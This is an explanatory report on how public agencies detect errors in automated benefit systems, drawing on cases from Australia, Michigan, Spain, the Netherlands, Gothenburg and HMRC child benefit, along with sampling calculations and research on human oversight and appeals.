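A short calculation can test this. If a fault affects a share *p* of all recipients, a randomly chosen file is free of it with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* files are all free of it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one file contains the fault is:

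```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The table applies this to a sample of 3,311.

| Share of recipients affected | Number of people, out of 2.67 million | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26,700 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2,670 | 96% |
| 0.01% | 267 | 28% |
| 0.001% | 27 | 3% |

A sample of this size will almost certainly include a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. The agency would need to review about 30,000 files, nine times as many as it did, to have a 95% chance of including a fault that affects 0.01% of recipients.

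The 26,409 overpayments built up over more than twelve years, so the number in any one fortnight was probably much lower. If a tenth were running at the same time, they would have affected about 0.1% of recipients, and a single year's sample would have had a 96% chance of including at least one. Twelve such samples would have included about 40. On these assumptions, sample size does not explain why the reviewers missed the error. This calculation is an illustration, not the auditors' explanation. It assumes every recipient was equally likely to be chosen, but the agency weights its results, which suggests that it samples some groups more heavily than others.

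Finding one affected file may not be enough either. If a fault affected 0.1% of cases, the 2023–24 sample would be expected to include about three affected people among the 953 with wrong payments, and the chance of it including at least three would be 64%. Different reviewers might have handled them, and each might have corrected the file and moved on, like the caseworker who paid the roofer. More than 90% of the agency's reviews find at least one discrepancy, usually something the pensioner failed to report, so one more case of missing savings would hardly stand out. Reviewers need to record the cause of each error in enough detail for someone to notice when three errors have the same cause.

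Very small samples can mislead, because they can show high accuracy by chance. The Department of Veterans' Affairs, which pays the age pension to about 3,800 veterans and their partners, completed 178 claims in the six months to April 2022. It checked two of them and found both correct, a score of 100%. Over three years it checked 76 claims and found 47 correct, or 62%. At that rate, two randomly chosen claims would both be correct 38% of the time.

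### Reviews that repeat the system's calculation

The formula so far assumes that a reviewer who opens an affected file will recognise the fault. If she does so only with probability *r*, the chance that the whole review detects it becomes:

```
1 − (1 − p × r)^n
```

For a fault that affects 0.1% of recipients and a sample of 3,311, the results are:

| Chance that a reviewer recognises the fault | Chance that the review detects it |
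|---|---|
| 100% | 96% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 0 | 0 |

The situation in the last row can easily happen. Suppose a reviewer of the heating allowance visits the roofer and confirms from his payslips that he earned $600 in each of four weeks. She enters the figures into the program, which again divides by four and refuses him. The facts are right and the new result matches the old one, so she marks the decision as correct. She could review every applicant in the country this way without finding the fault. When *r* is zero, the formula gives zero for a sample of any size.

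Pension reviewers would have had the same problem if they had confirmed what a person owned and then relied on ISIS for the calculation. This too is an illustration, not the auditors' account of how the reviewers worked. But in its own review of the error, the agency named closely related causes. Staff learned to trust the system's calculations and received little training in doing them by hand, and nobody independently checked them on a large scale.

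The agency knew about the weakness by August 2019, when an internal audit found that it relied on staff, helpdesk queries and complaints to notice faults in ISIS, and that this would not detect them proactively, particularly in uncommon situations. Four months later the agency released the repair that failed. Its annual assurance statements continued to describe its controls as effective.

In 2023–24 the agency's quality officers carried out more than 30,000 checks on age pension work, about as many as it would take to find a fault affecting 0.01% of recipients. But these checks assessed the work of individual officers and were selected based on each officer's past accuracy. They were much more likely to reveal that someone had typed in the wrong bank balance than that ISIS had failed to use a correct one.

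### Working out a payment from the law

Independent recalculation means working out a decision from the law and the facts without using the system under test. For one part of the pension's means test, this involves applying the rate of return that the law assumes for a pensioner's financial assets, rather than using what they actually earned. In September 2025, the assumed rate was 0.75% a year on a single person's first $64,200 and 2.75% on the rest.

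Suppose a single woman has $50,000 in the bank and $400,000 in superannuation, and that the law counts both as financial assets. A reviewer can calculate her assumed income with and without the superannuation:

```
Without:  0.75% of  50,000  =     375.00

With:     0.75% of  64,200  =     481.50
          2.75% of 385,800  =  10,609.50
          Total             =  11,091.00
```

If ISIS shows $375, the reviewer knows something is missing. She doesn't need to read code or know that a 2010 release changed how people transfer between payments.

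Deciding what to count is harder than the arithmetic. The audit office gives the example of income streams, such as regular payments from a retirement fund. The means test treats an income stream as an asset or as income depending on when the person bought it, where the money came from and how long the payments will last, among other things. A reviewer has to know these rules well enough to apply them without the software, but Services Australia had trained few of its staff to do so.

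An agency could instead write a second calculator from the law and run it on every pensioner's data, which would remove the need to sample. This calculator would not have to take claims, send letters or make payments, so it could be much smaller and simpler than ISIS. Its programmers should not see the old code or business rules, or they may copy the same mistakes. They may still make their own mistakes in reading the law. The three coders who translated the Australian Copyright Act rarely agreed, so the agency should expect the two calculators to disagree often and will need lawyers to settle the disagreements.

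The second calculator also needs data that doesn't come from the system it checks. In the superannuation error, the agency held the right details, but ISIS did not use them when it assessed people who transferred. A calculator that read the incomplete assessment would have produced the same wrong pension. To find the error, it would have had to read the person's earlier record or get the balance from the superannuation fund.

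A small, targeted sample may be the best choice for an agency that can't afford a second calculator or 30,000 reviews. In the weeks after the June 2010 release, staff could have picked 60 people with superannuation whom the new software had just transferred, and calculated their pensions by hand. If the fault affected 5% of that group, the sample would have had a 95% chance of including at least one affected person. Officials can choose such a sample without suspecting superannuation in advance, as long as they know what the latest release changed. In this case, the instruction to watch the transfers was already in the specification.

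The audit office recommended that Services Australia document the rules in ISIS, check whether its automated processes produce correct pension rates, and report the results. The agency agreed. The work will take time, since a project to fill gaps in the ISIS documentation was only a quarter complete in September 2024.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

If a system makes errors very often, checking two files may be enough to reveal them. From October 2013 to August 2015, the unemployment insurance agency in the US state of Michigan used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. In most cases the software found the discrepancy, classified it as fraud and imposed the penalty without any human review. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, which the claimant also had to repay.

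The agency never published how MiDAS worked. Most of what outsiders know comes from lawsuits, which Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* and Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, draw on, and some of it consists of the claimants' allegations. On these accounts, MiDAS made three assumptions:

- A person's wages for a quarter were spread evenly over its 13 weeks.
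- If an employer and a former employee gave different accounts, the employer was right.
- A person who did not answer an online questionnaire within ten days had committed fraud.

The first assumption produced false evidence of work. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015, lost his job at the beginning of February and claimed benefits. The Michigan agency divided his earnings by 13 and concluded that he had earned $723.62 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when he was unemployed. It should not have averaged his earnings at all, because his claim depended on whether he had worked in the weeks it covered. The heating allowance program, by contrast, was wrong because it failed to average over the whole period that the law specified.

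The second assumption affected Carmelita Colvin, a cleaner whose employer reported that she had resigned. Colvin said that the company had suspended her and never called her back. At a hearing more than five years later, the employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. The software had made no arithmetic error in Colvin's case, so testing its calculations would not have helped her; someone had to ask the employer what the report was based on.

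The third assumption was risky because MiDAS searched up to six years of old records. Many of the people it questioned no longer claimed benefits and had no reason to look at their online accounts. Gilman reports that the agency did not send a letter or email telling them a questionnaire was waiting.

### Reading the 93% error rate

In 2016 the agency began to review the findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases and that 93% of the findings reviewed so far were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count behind this figure as 20,965 out of 22,427. A fuller review followed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for everyone who had not appealed.

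| Findings | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Begun by the computer and passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The widely quoted 93% describes only the first batch. The agency reversed about 70% of all findings in the final review, or roughly 44,000. These figures do not establish that investigators halved the error rate, because MiDAS may have passed them different kinds of cases from the ones it decided alone.

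A reversal also did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency stated that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. However, the agency was assessing cases in which it had been at fault, and its other figures make this claim less certain. By May 2017 it had reviewed about half the cases with some staff involvement, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons it had reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. Without weekly figures from the employer, it could not show that those people had been overpaid. The safest conclusion is that most of the fraud findings lacked adequate evidence and that nobody knows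 exactly how many people had been overpaid.

The agency used MiDAS to make findings by computer for 22 months. If 85% of those findings were wrong, two randomly chosen files had a 98% chance of including at least one wrong finding. An official could have checked both files in a day or two by telephoning the employers and asking which weeks each person had worked.

To catch the error, a reviewer would still have had to reject the agency's own method of averaging wages. The agency accepted this practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, and the figures from May 2017 show that staff had also taken part in findings based on it. A reviewer who followed it would have divided Grifka's wages by 13, obtained $723.62 and confirmed the fraud finding. Human review does little good if the reviewer makes the same assumption as the software. A proper check was also difficult because, as the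 agency found, employers often failed to supply a weekly breakdown. Without one, an agency can leave the question open or drop the accusation, but it can't treat an average as proof.

The totals were another warning sign. Gilman reports that suspected fraud increased fivefold within a year and that the penalties the state collected rose from $3 million to $69 million annually. The difference would have been obvious if the agency had run MiDAS alongside its 30-year-old predecessor before accusing anyone. A large increase is a good reason to check individual cases, although it does not prove that the new system is wrong, because the old one may have missed much of the fraud. Michigan had fewer people to do these checks than before, because it had laid off nearly its entire fraud investigation unit when it introduced the software.

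### Testing Spain's BOSCO program from outside

People outside government can also recalculate decisions if the rules are public. Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, and government software called BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify. Electricity companies submit the applications and receive the result.

Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom, built an online questionnaire that used the published rules to tell people whether they were entitled to the discount. If it accepted someone whom BOSCO refused, either the two had used different facts or one of them had applied the rules wrongly. Civio then used Spain's transparency law to obtain technical documentation and test results for BOSCO. It reported that the program refused some people who met the legal conditions, including some who received widows' pensions.

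The Spanish government refused to release the source code, arguing that disclosure would infringe intellectual property and endanger security. Two courts accepted the refusal, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned their decisions and held that Civio was entitled to the code.

Civio found errors years before it won the right to read the code, so people can test a program with written rules without its source code. Reading the code allows a more complete check, because test results cover only the cases that somebody tried, while the code contains the rule for every case, including combinations of pension, income and family size that no applicant has yet reported to Civio. A reader can compare each rule with the regulation, as Deloitte did in Australia. Access to the code would be less useful for a learned model like Rotterdam's.

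Civio could not count the people BOSCO had wrongly refused, because it had no access to the applications. It depended on people who used its questionnaire and noticed that its result differed from BOSCO's. The government, however, could run a second calculator on every past application for which it still has the data, and examine each refusal on which the two programs disagree.

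## Finding errors through caseworkers, complaints and appeals

Few agencies check their decisions with a second calculator like Civio's. Without one, an agency usually learns of a fault when a caseworker doubts a result, a claimant complains or an appeal officer overturns a decision. Services Australia relied on such people to notice faults in its pension software. But people who can't see how a system reached a result often have no reason to doubt it, and if they do doubt it, they may be unable to show what is wrong.

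### What oversight rules assume about caseworkers

Many laws require a person to take part when software helps to decide a case. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such laws, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the European Union's data protection law does. Another 14 emphasise that staff are free to overrule the software, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word.

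Green argues that these policies depend on abilities that people mostly lack. An agency can comply with a ban on fully automated decisions by having an official click "approve". Letting staff overrule the software helps only if they can tell its good results from its bad ones, and in most of the research Green reviews, they couldn't. Police officers in London judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges did overrule risk scores, but often to detain defendants the tool had recommended releasing. Policies on meaningful involvement call for staff to understand the software and weigh other information. But the experiments on explanations give little reason to think that understanding a model is enough, and training reduces people's deference to software without removing it.

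Green thinks oversight is difficult partly because agencies adopt software that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its bad predictions, which is harder than making their own. He also thinks oversight rules can do harm by reassuring the public about faulty systems and shifting blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their staff can oversee a system, and to win public approval, before using it.

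His argument is most convincing for systems that predict behaviour. The roofer's caseworker, by contrast, only has to divide by twelve, not outdo a prediction. Even for predictions, the evidence is mixed. Green cites an evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool which found that staff overrode many of its errors. Those staff had the allegations about each family as well as the score.

### Experiments on following wrong advice

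Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to defer to automated results and discount evidence against them. More recent studies suggest that its strength varies a great deal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that the rate of following incorrect advice from an AI system was 9.0% among members of the American public (143 cases) and 3.9% among cadets at the West Point military academy (20 cases).

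Both rates are low, but the experiment measured only how often people followed a wrong recommendation. It did not measure another kind of automation bias, missing a problem because the software raised no alert. Benefit agencies have good reason to worry about those omissions, as Australia's superannuation error shows.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. In many benefit offices, caseworkers can accept the software's result with one click but need to fill in a form and get a supervisor's approval to change it.

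The people in an experiment may also have less reason to care than officials do. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Many of the others had used paid online workers, who earn more by working fast, on unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. This is a small set of studies, but it suggests that Green's conclusion is too pessimistic for experienced staff doing familiar work. That is less reassuring where an agency has replaced such staff with temporary workers or, like Michigan, laid them off.

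Planners still often guess how well human review will work. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which a language model flags possible errors in American food assistance for a person to review before payment. The simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that reach them. That figure may be about right, but the estimated savings depend on it.

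### Time, independent facts and authority

A caseworker who handles 60 files in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If adding up twelve weeks of pay and applying the statute by hand takes her fifteen minutes, she will rarely do it, however well the agency has trained her. An agency without time to check every file this way could check a few at random, along with decisions that stop someone's income.

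The caseworker also needs facts that don't come from the system. For the roofer, a calendar of the twelve weeks and a phone call to his employer would help. Green mentions a related technique, asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion, which has improved results in some experiments. In a benefit office, the caseworker could write down roughly what she expects the person to receive before opening the calculation.

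Finally, she needs the authority to overrule the software without harming her career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that targets for the number of cases handled can penalize staff for stopping to disagree. Finding faults also takes more than the authority to change one file. The caseworker who paid the roofer had that authority, but she also needed a way to send the case to someone who could read the rule.

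An agency can test whether its reviewers would notice a fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including cases with known errors in training. An agency could also mix 50 invented files with wrong results into ordinary work, provided no real payment depends on them. If staff catch ten, a reviewer has about a 20% chance of recognising this kind of fault, and the agency can use that figure in the sampling formula instead of assuming 100%. Ugale (2026) similarly argues in *Bias in the Loop* that pilots and audits of fraud detection should examine how examiners use risk scores in practice, as well as whether the scores are accurate.

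### Letters that let people spot a mistake

Claimants know things that caseworkers don't, such as whether they worked last week or still live in the country, but they can use this knowledge only if the agency tells them what it believes about them. The table compares three letters that the heating allowance agency could have sent the roofer.

| Wording of the letter | What the roofer can check |
|---|---|
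| "Your income is too high." | Almost nothing, since he doesn't know which income or which limit the agency used |
| "Your average weekly income is $600. The limit is $400." | He has four payslips of $600, which seem to confirm the figure |
| "From 11 December to 3 March you earned $2,400. We divided this by 4 weeks, which gives $600. The limit is $400." | Those dates cover twelve weeks, so the agency divided by the wrong number |

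The third letter is just one sentence longer than the second, but the agency can send it only if the program stores the total and the divisor, and if someone writes the text from what the program does. If a policy officer had written "your average income over the past twelve weeks was $600", the letter would have been clear and detailed but false, and it would have hidden the error.

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that notices tell people how the agency reached its decision and what they would have to present to contest it. It also recommends keeping old versions of the software, so that the agency can reproduce a decision when someone challenges it. Otherwise a reviewer may rerun the case on a newer version, get a different answer and never learn what went wrong. Some systems don't keep the records needed to reproduce a decision. Citron reported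 in 2008 that the benefits systems of Colorado and Texas recorded neither the facts nor the rules behind each step of a decision.

*Fairness in Automated Decision-Making Systems*, from the American health law campaign group NHeLP, adds that people should be able to tell that a system was involved, a requirement agencies easily forget. A claimant who does not know this will probably blame an unfriendly caseworker or her own paperwork, and her complaint will describe the wrong problem.

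Even when the letter is clear, people face other obstacles to appealing. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists missing information about how to appeal, cost, time and people's ignorance of their rights. Someone who has just lost a benefit has little money for a lawyer and may take a small job or borrow from relatives before the appeal office replies.

### From a complaint to a recognised fault

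Suppose a system makes 40 wrong decisions a month and people contest 5% of them, or two a month. Reviewers correct both, but they trace only one in ten contested decisions to the system and treat the rest as one-off mistakes. On average, the agency then traces an error to the system once every five months, during which the system makes 200 wrong decisions.

Five months is the average, but there is about a 9% chance that a whole year passes without a signal. Each wrong decision has a 1 in 200 chance of producing one, so the chance that all 480 wrong decisions in a year produce none is 0.995 to the power of 480. The next table shows what would change if more people contested their decisions or if reviewers traced more of the contests.

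| Change | Contested | Traced to the system | Wrong decisions per signal, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 200 |
| Clearer letters double the number of contests | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| Reviewers trace half of all contests | 5% | 50% | 40 |
| Both | 10% | 50% | 20 |

In this example, better tracing helps more than better letters, and the agency has more control over it. The letters are still worth improving because they help the people who receive them. Neither change would help much in finding errors in a claimant's favour, because people seldom contest a payment that is too high. That may be one reason the Australian superannuation error lasted so long.

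Appeals are poorly suited to tracing faults because their purpose is to settle individual cases. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, from companies, universities, public bodies and others. The submitters disagreed about what the ability to contest a decision involves, but they agreed that it exists to protect individuals. An appeal officer who corrects one person's payment has served that purpose, even if the fault that caused the error remains in the system.

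Cost also makes it harder to find a program's errors through hearings. American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed partly by weighing its cost against its benefit, and Citron argues that this test would usually rule out expert testimony on how a program works. The roofer loses $1,560 a year. If an expert charges $25,000 to examine the program, a hearing about his case alone could not justify the fee. The 1,920 people whom the program refused before anyone recognised the fault together lose about $3 million a year, but each hearing considers only one person's loss.

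Many errors can share a cause that goes unnoticed, even when no software is involved. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gave its staff flawed guidance, and as a result wrongly recorded 26,000 people who care for relatives as having received too much carer's allowance. It pursued some of them for debts. According to Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, the department has to review 200,000 cases to find everyone affected, which will take about two years.

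### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and can reclaim the money later. From 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that not having Dutch nationality raised a person's score, and that officials had to look for problems without being told why a score was high.

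Much of the harm came from what staff did after the model had run, or without using it at all. A separate team investigated childminding agencies it suspected of fraud and stopped their customers' benefits, often before anyone had examined a family's own case. Officials also reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents who could not document a small part of their costs. They believed the law required this, and the highest administrative court agreed until 2019. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

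Parents found it hard to contest these decisions because they often couldn't learn what they had done wrong. They sent in contracts and receipts, and officials asked for more without explaining what was missing. Some parents later requested their files and received pages that officials had largely blacked out.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax authority's benefits department, wrote an internal memo about an investigation of a childminding agency. She concluded that the department had treated the parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families affected by the same investigation. He called their treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended apologies and compensation.

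The parents waited more than two years for compensation, until journalists and two members of parliament had pursued the matter and an outside committee had reported. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

Complaints therefore did help to uncover the unfair treatment. By the summer of 2017, a lawyer inside the department and an ombudsman outside it had both identified it from individual families' cases, and the further delay came from people who did not act. But both warnings were about stopped benefits rather than the risk model, because parents could complain about losing a benefit but could not know that their nationality had raised their score. The Dutch data protection authority's investigation made the role of nationality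 clear, and the authority published its findings in July 2020.

### School places in Gothenburg

In 2020 the Swedish city of Gothenburg assigned children to secondary schools using software that measured the distance from home to school in a straight line. A wide river divides the city, so the software placed many children in schools that looked close on a map but were impractical to reach.

Each family received one placement and could appeal against it. Such an appeal is about whether that child should have another school. By then the nearer schools were filling up, and parents could not see other families' results, so a parent might reasonably have thought that the local school was full.

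Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher with a legal background, challenged the placements as a whole in court. The city described the software as a support tool for its officials. Kronblad lost the case. The court expected her to prove that the system had operated unlawfully, although she did not have the code, which the city held.

A court can fairly expect a claimant to offer some evidence. But the evidence Kronblad could collect, such as addresses and travel routes, could at most show a pattern of bad results, and the city held the explanation. A more workable rule would require the claimant to show the pattern and the city to explain it. One city official with a map of the bridges could also have checked the results in an afternoon by comparing the straight-line distance with the actual route for 20 children.

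### Child benefit and missing return flights

About 6.9 million British families receive child benefit, and most of them have no contact with the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), for years. To find parents who had moved abroad without reporting it, HMRC arranged for the Home Office, the interior ministry, to check claimants against airline data. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, explains how these checks led HMRC to suspend payments to thousands of people who had never left.

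The airline data recorded people's intention to travel, so it could still show a departure if someone cancelled at the last minute. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family that never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Because the match used only flight data, a family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed to have stayed abroad. So did people from Northern Ireland who flew out of the province, returned through Ireland and drove across the border.

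HMRC knew the data could not prove where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked tax records for signs that the person still had a job in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, those staff weren't available, so it used temporary workers. It considered the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension.

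HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment by hand. But without the employment records, a temporary worker had little except the travel match to go on, so the match largely determined the result. This is close to what Green describes, since a person took part in every decision but HMRC had removed the independent evidence that made her involvement useful.

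HMRC discovered another change only after the rollout had begun. The pilot had covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout data went back five years, so the match could flag a parent for an absence that had ended before her child was born. The share of claimants whom the Home Office matched had stayed about the same, so the change did not show in the totals.

The letters told parents that HMRC had suspended their payments and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain. Parents who had never emigrated could see at once that something was wrong, which may be why so many called. Proving that they lived in Britain was harder. HMRC sent people who had travelled within most of Europe a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which it had not tested on anyone. The National Audit Office reports that claimants described having to send large volumes of bank statements or medical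 records.

### Ten weeks to notice

HMRC recognised the problem around mid-October 2025, about ten weeks after the rollout began, and stopped opening new cases at the end of the month. It recognised the problem far sooner than governments did in most of the cases described so far. The error took a regular payment away from thousands of people at once, and they could recognise it without knowing any law or arithmetic. It hit Northern Ireland especially hard. About 800 of those affected lived there, and reporters could find several families with the same story. *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, published by The Detail, describes how The Detail and the Guardian revealed that the data showed flights out but not back.

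The calls also held an earlier warning. The National Audit Office divided each week's calls by the number of open cases.

| Week beginning | Open cases | Calls | Calls per 100 open cases | New cases opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 3,038 | 132 | 4 | 1,438 |
| 22 September | 5,252 | 403 | 8 | 2,520 |
| 29 September | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13 | 3,607 |
| 6 October | 12,507 | 1,486 | 12 | 4,024 |
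| 13 October | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13 | 4,599 |
| 20 October | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13 | 5,240 |

HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more cases, so the rising number of calls alone did not alarm it. But the number of calls per case tripled in the second half of September and then stayed high. Part of this increase may reflect the time people took to receive and react to a letter. The increase would still have been a good reason to telephone 20 of the callers at the beginning of October. HMRC opened about 9,800 cases, two-fifths of the total, later that month, in the two weeks from 13 October.

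Formal complaints were even less informative. HMRC pointed out that complaints about child benefit as a whole had not risen, but the 23,794 people affected were about one in 290 of all recipients, so their complaints could easily go unnoticed in the total. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, and it cited the low figures for complaints and compensation when auditors asked about people's experience. Parents who got their money back after weeks of phone calls may not have complained or sought compensation because they didn't want to fill in another form.

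HMRC found more people whose payments it had wrongly suspended as it worked through the cases. It had confirmed more than 3,600 people as eligible by the end of October, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, and 14,994 by the end of November, according to Laleye's *HMRC warning* (2025). The National Audit Office puts the share wrongly suspended at 59%, or about 14,000 people, as of April 2026. Its press notice, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives the number as "over 8000", probably because it leaves out the 5,327 people whose payments HMRC restored after checking employment records.

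None of these counts is exact. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of the 14,000 may have been abroad after all. But it also stopped paying people who did not reply, so some of the 38% it classed as ineligible may have been parents who gave up on the form.

### What lawsuits uncover

Courts, unlike a complaints office, can order an agency to hand over documents and make its officials and suppliers answer questions under oath. People learned what the software did this way in Arkansas and in the Horizon trial. In the 71 American court dockets that Gules-Guctas studied, the causes of the faults crossed legal, organisational and technical boundaries. Gules-Guctas concludes that agencies need coordinated oversight of all three areas and should not rely on fixing faults after the event.

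An earlier dissertation on the same subject, Gules-Guctas's *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), used interviews, court opinions, expert reports and transcripts of testimony. It found that lawsuits reveal types of error that formal audits miss. In fraud cases, for example, agencies treated a statistical correlation as proof of legal responsibility. An audit that only compares the software with its specification would not detect this, whereas a claimant's lawyer asks whether the agency can prove its accusation.

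The dissertation also describes how hard it is to get that far. Claimants received no explanation, or one they couldn't understand, and found it futile to question the system at hearings. Many saw the decision as an anomaly compared with their earlier dealings with the agency, which helped some of them realise that something had changed. They then had to persist without knowing the cause, and they needed a legal claim that a court would accept, usually that the state had denied them a fair procedure.

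These hurdles affect what the 71 dockets can show. A lawsuit is most likely when a fault costs many people a lot of money and a legal aid office sees several of them. Cuts to home care fit this description well. A fault that costs each person $10 a month, or that sends an investigator to an innocent person's home without reducing her benefit, may never reach a court. Most overpayments won't either, unless the agency demands the money back. Lawsuits also come late, since someone has to suffer a loss before suing.

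### Grouping complaints by cause

As with sampled files, reviewers should record the cause of each successful challenge. It is most useful to note whether the result changed because of new facts or whether the reviewer reached a different result from the same facts. If a claimant wins by sending in a missing payslip, the software may have worked properly. If the reviewer reaches a different answer from the same payslips the program used, either the reviewer or the program has misapplied the law, and someone who can read the rule should find out which.

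HMRC's case needs another category, for wrong data from an outside source. If a mother proves that she lives in Belfast, her case looks like an ordinary correction because she has supplied new facts. If the reviewer also records "Home Office travel match, no return flight", HMRC can count how often that source was wrong.

Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. A low overall rate does not rule out a flaw, so the agency also has to compare groups. Suppose the heating allowance agency refuses 10,000 people in a year and 60 of them win an appeal. That is 0.6%, too low to cause concern. An analyst then separates the refusals of people who had a payslip for every week from the rest.

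| Refused applicants | Refusals | Successful appeals | Successful appeals per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip for every week | 8,800 | 15 | 1.7 |
| At least one week without a payslip | 1,200 | 45 | 37.5 |

The second group wins 22 times as often. If the analyst had divided the same 60 appeals by office or caseworker, she might have seen nothing unusual. She can't try every possible division, and if she tries hundreds, some will look striking by chance. If the program records which rules it used in each decision, she can start with those. She can also group the appeals by the date of the latest software release, since a fault introduced by a release will show up as a jump in the win rate. In either case, she has to open a few files to see whether the pattern has a real cause.

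The agency also needs to combine its records. Confused people contact the helpdesk, persistent ones appeal, and those who have tried everything else turn to members of parliament or ombudsmen. If each office keeps a separate list with different codes, cases with the same cause may look unrelated. Outside groups sometimes do this work instead. NHeLP and its partners, for example, run a hub where lawyers fighting benefit cuts in different American states share what they have found.

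Two cases with the same facts but different results should be enough to start an inquiry. The agency should name a person to receive such cases, ideally someone who knows both the benefit and the software, and set a deadline for that person to reply. A higher threshold would delay the inquiry. In the example of 40 wrong decisions a month, waiting for five recognised signals would take about two years.

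Agencies need another way to find errors that affect people who never complain. When HMRC restarted its scheme in March 2026, it opened only 50 cases a week, checked the quality of every one and made follow-up calls to claimants. An agency could make similar calls after any large software change, phoning 100 people whose payments have just stopped to ask whether the facts in their letters are true. If 10% of the letters were wrong, the chance that none of the 100 people would report an error would be less than one in 30,000, provided that they all answered the phone and the letters contained enough facts to check.

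## Informing leaders, stopping a faulty system and correcting its decisions

A caseworker who recognises a fault can usually correct only the file they are handling. A senior official has to decide whether to switch off part of the system, pay for a repair or repay thousands of people. Senior officials rarely use the software and depend on what their staff tell them. If they know little about the system, they may not notice what their staff have left out.

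### What to put in a briefing

The head of the heating allowance agency needs to know which decisions the program makes, which law it applies, what her staff have tested and what nobody has checked, but not how `count` treats a blank. The table gives two versions of a briefing, either of which officials could write in good faith.

| Subject | Reassuring version | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
| What is automated | "The program supports staff in assessing claims." | "The program works out average income and refuses claims. Staff do not redo the sum." |
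| Legal basis | "The program complies with the Act." | "The Act requires a twelve-week average. No lawyer has compared the program with it." |
| Testing | "Testing is complete." | "We ran 200 cases and all passed. Every one had a payslip for each week." |
| What is unknown | "There are no known issues." | "We have not tested weeks without pay. They feature in 45 of last year's 60 successful appeals." |

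The second version is no more technical than the first, but after reading it she can order a test of blank weeks or ask to see the 45 appeals. To question the first version, she would already have to know what a complete test involves.

### Controls "operating effectively"

Services Australia sends annual assurance statements to the Department of Social Services, which answers to the government for the accuracy of the age pension. From 2021–22 to 2023–24, the agency stated each year that it had a risk management plan, that risks were at an acceptable level, that controls were "in place and operating effectively", and that it had tested payments on schedule. The statements defined these controls as covering both system and processing errors. In the first two of those years, the agency was still repairing the fault that left out some pensioners' superannuation.

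The Australian National Audit Office looked for the evidence behind the 2023–24 statement. The agency's risk plan listed wrong payments caused by IT errors, but its remedies were fraud detection, compliance work, staff training, customer education and checks on who could log in, none of which was likely to reveal a mistake in the pension calculation. Staff had not reviewed the plan every quarter as required, and had tested no age pension transactions after payment that year. The assurance about testing could still have been literally true if the schedule contained no such tests.

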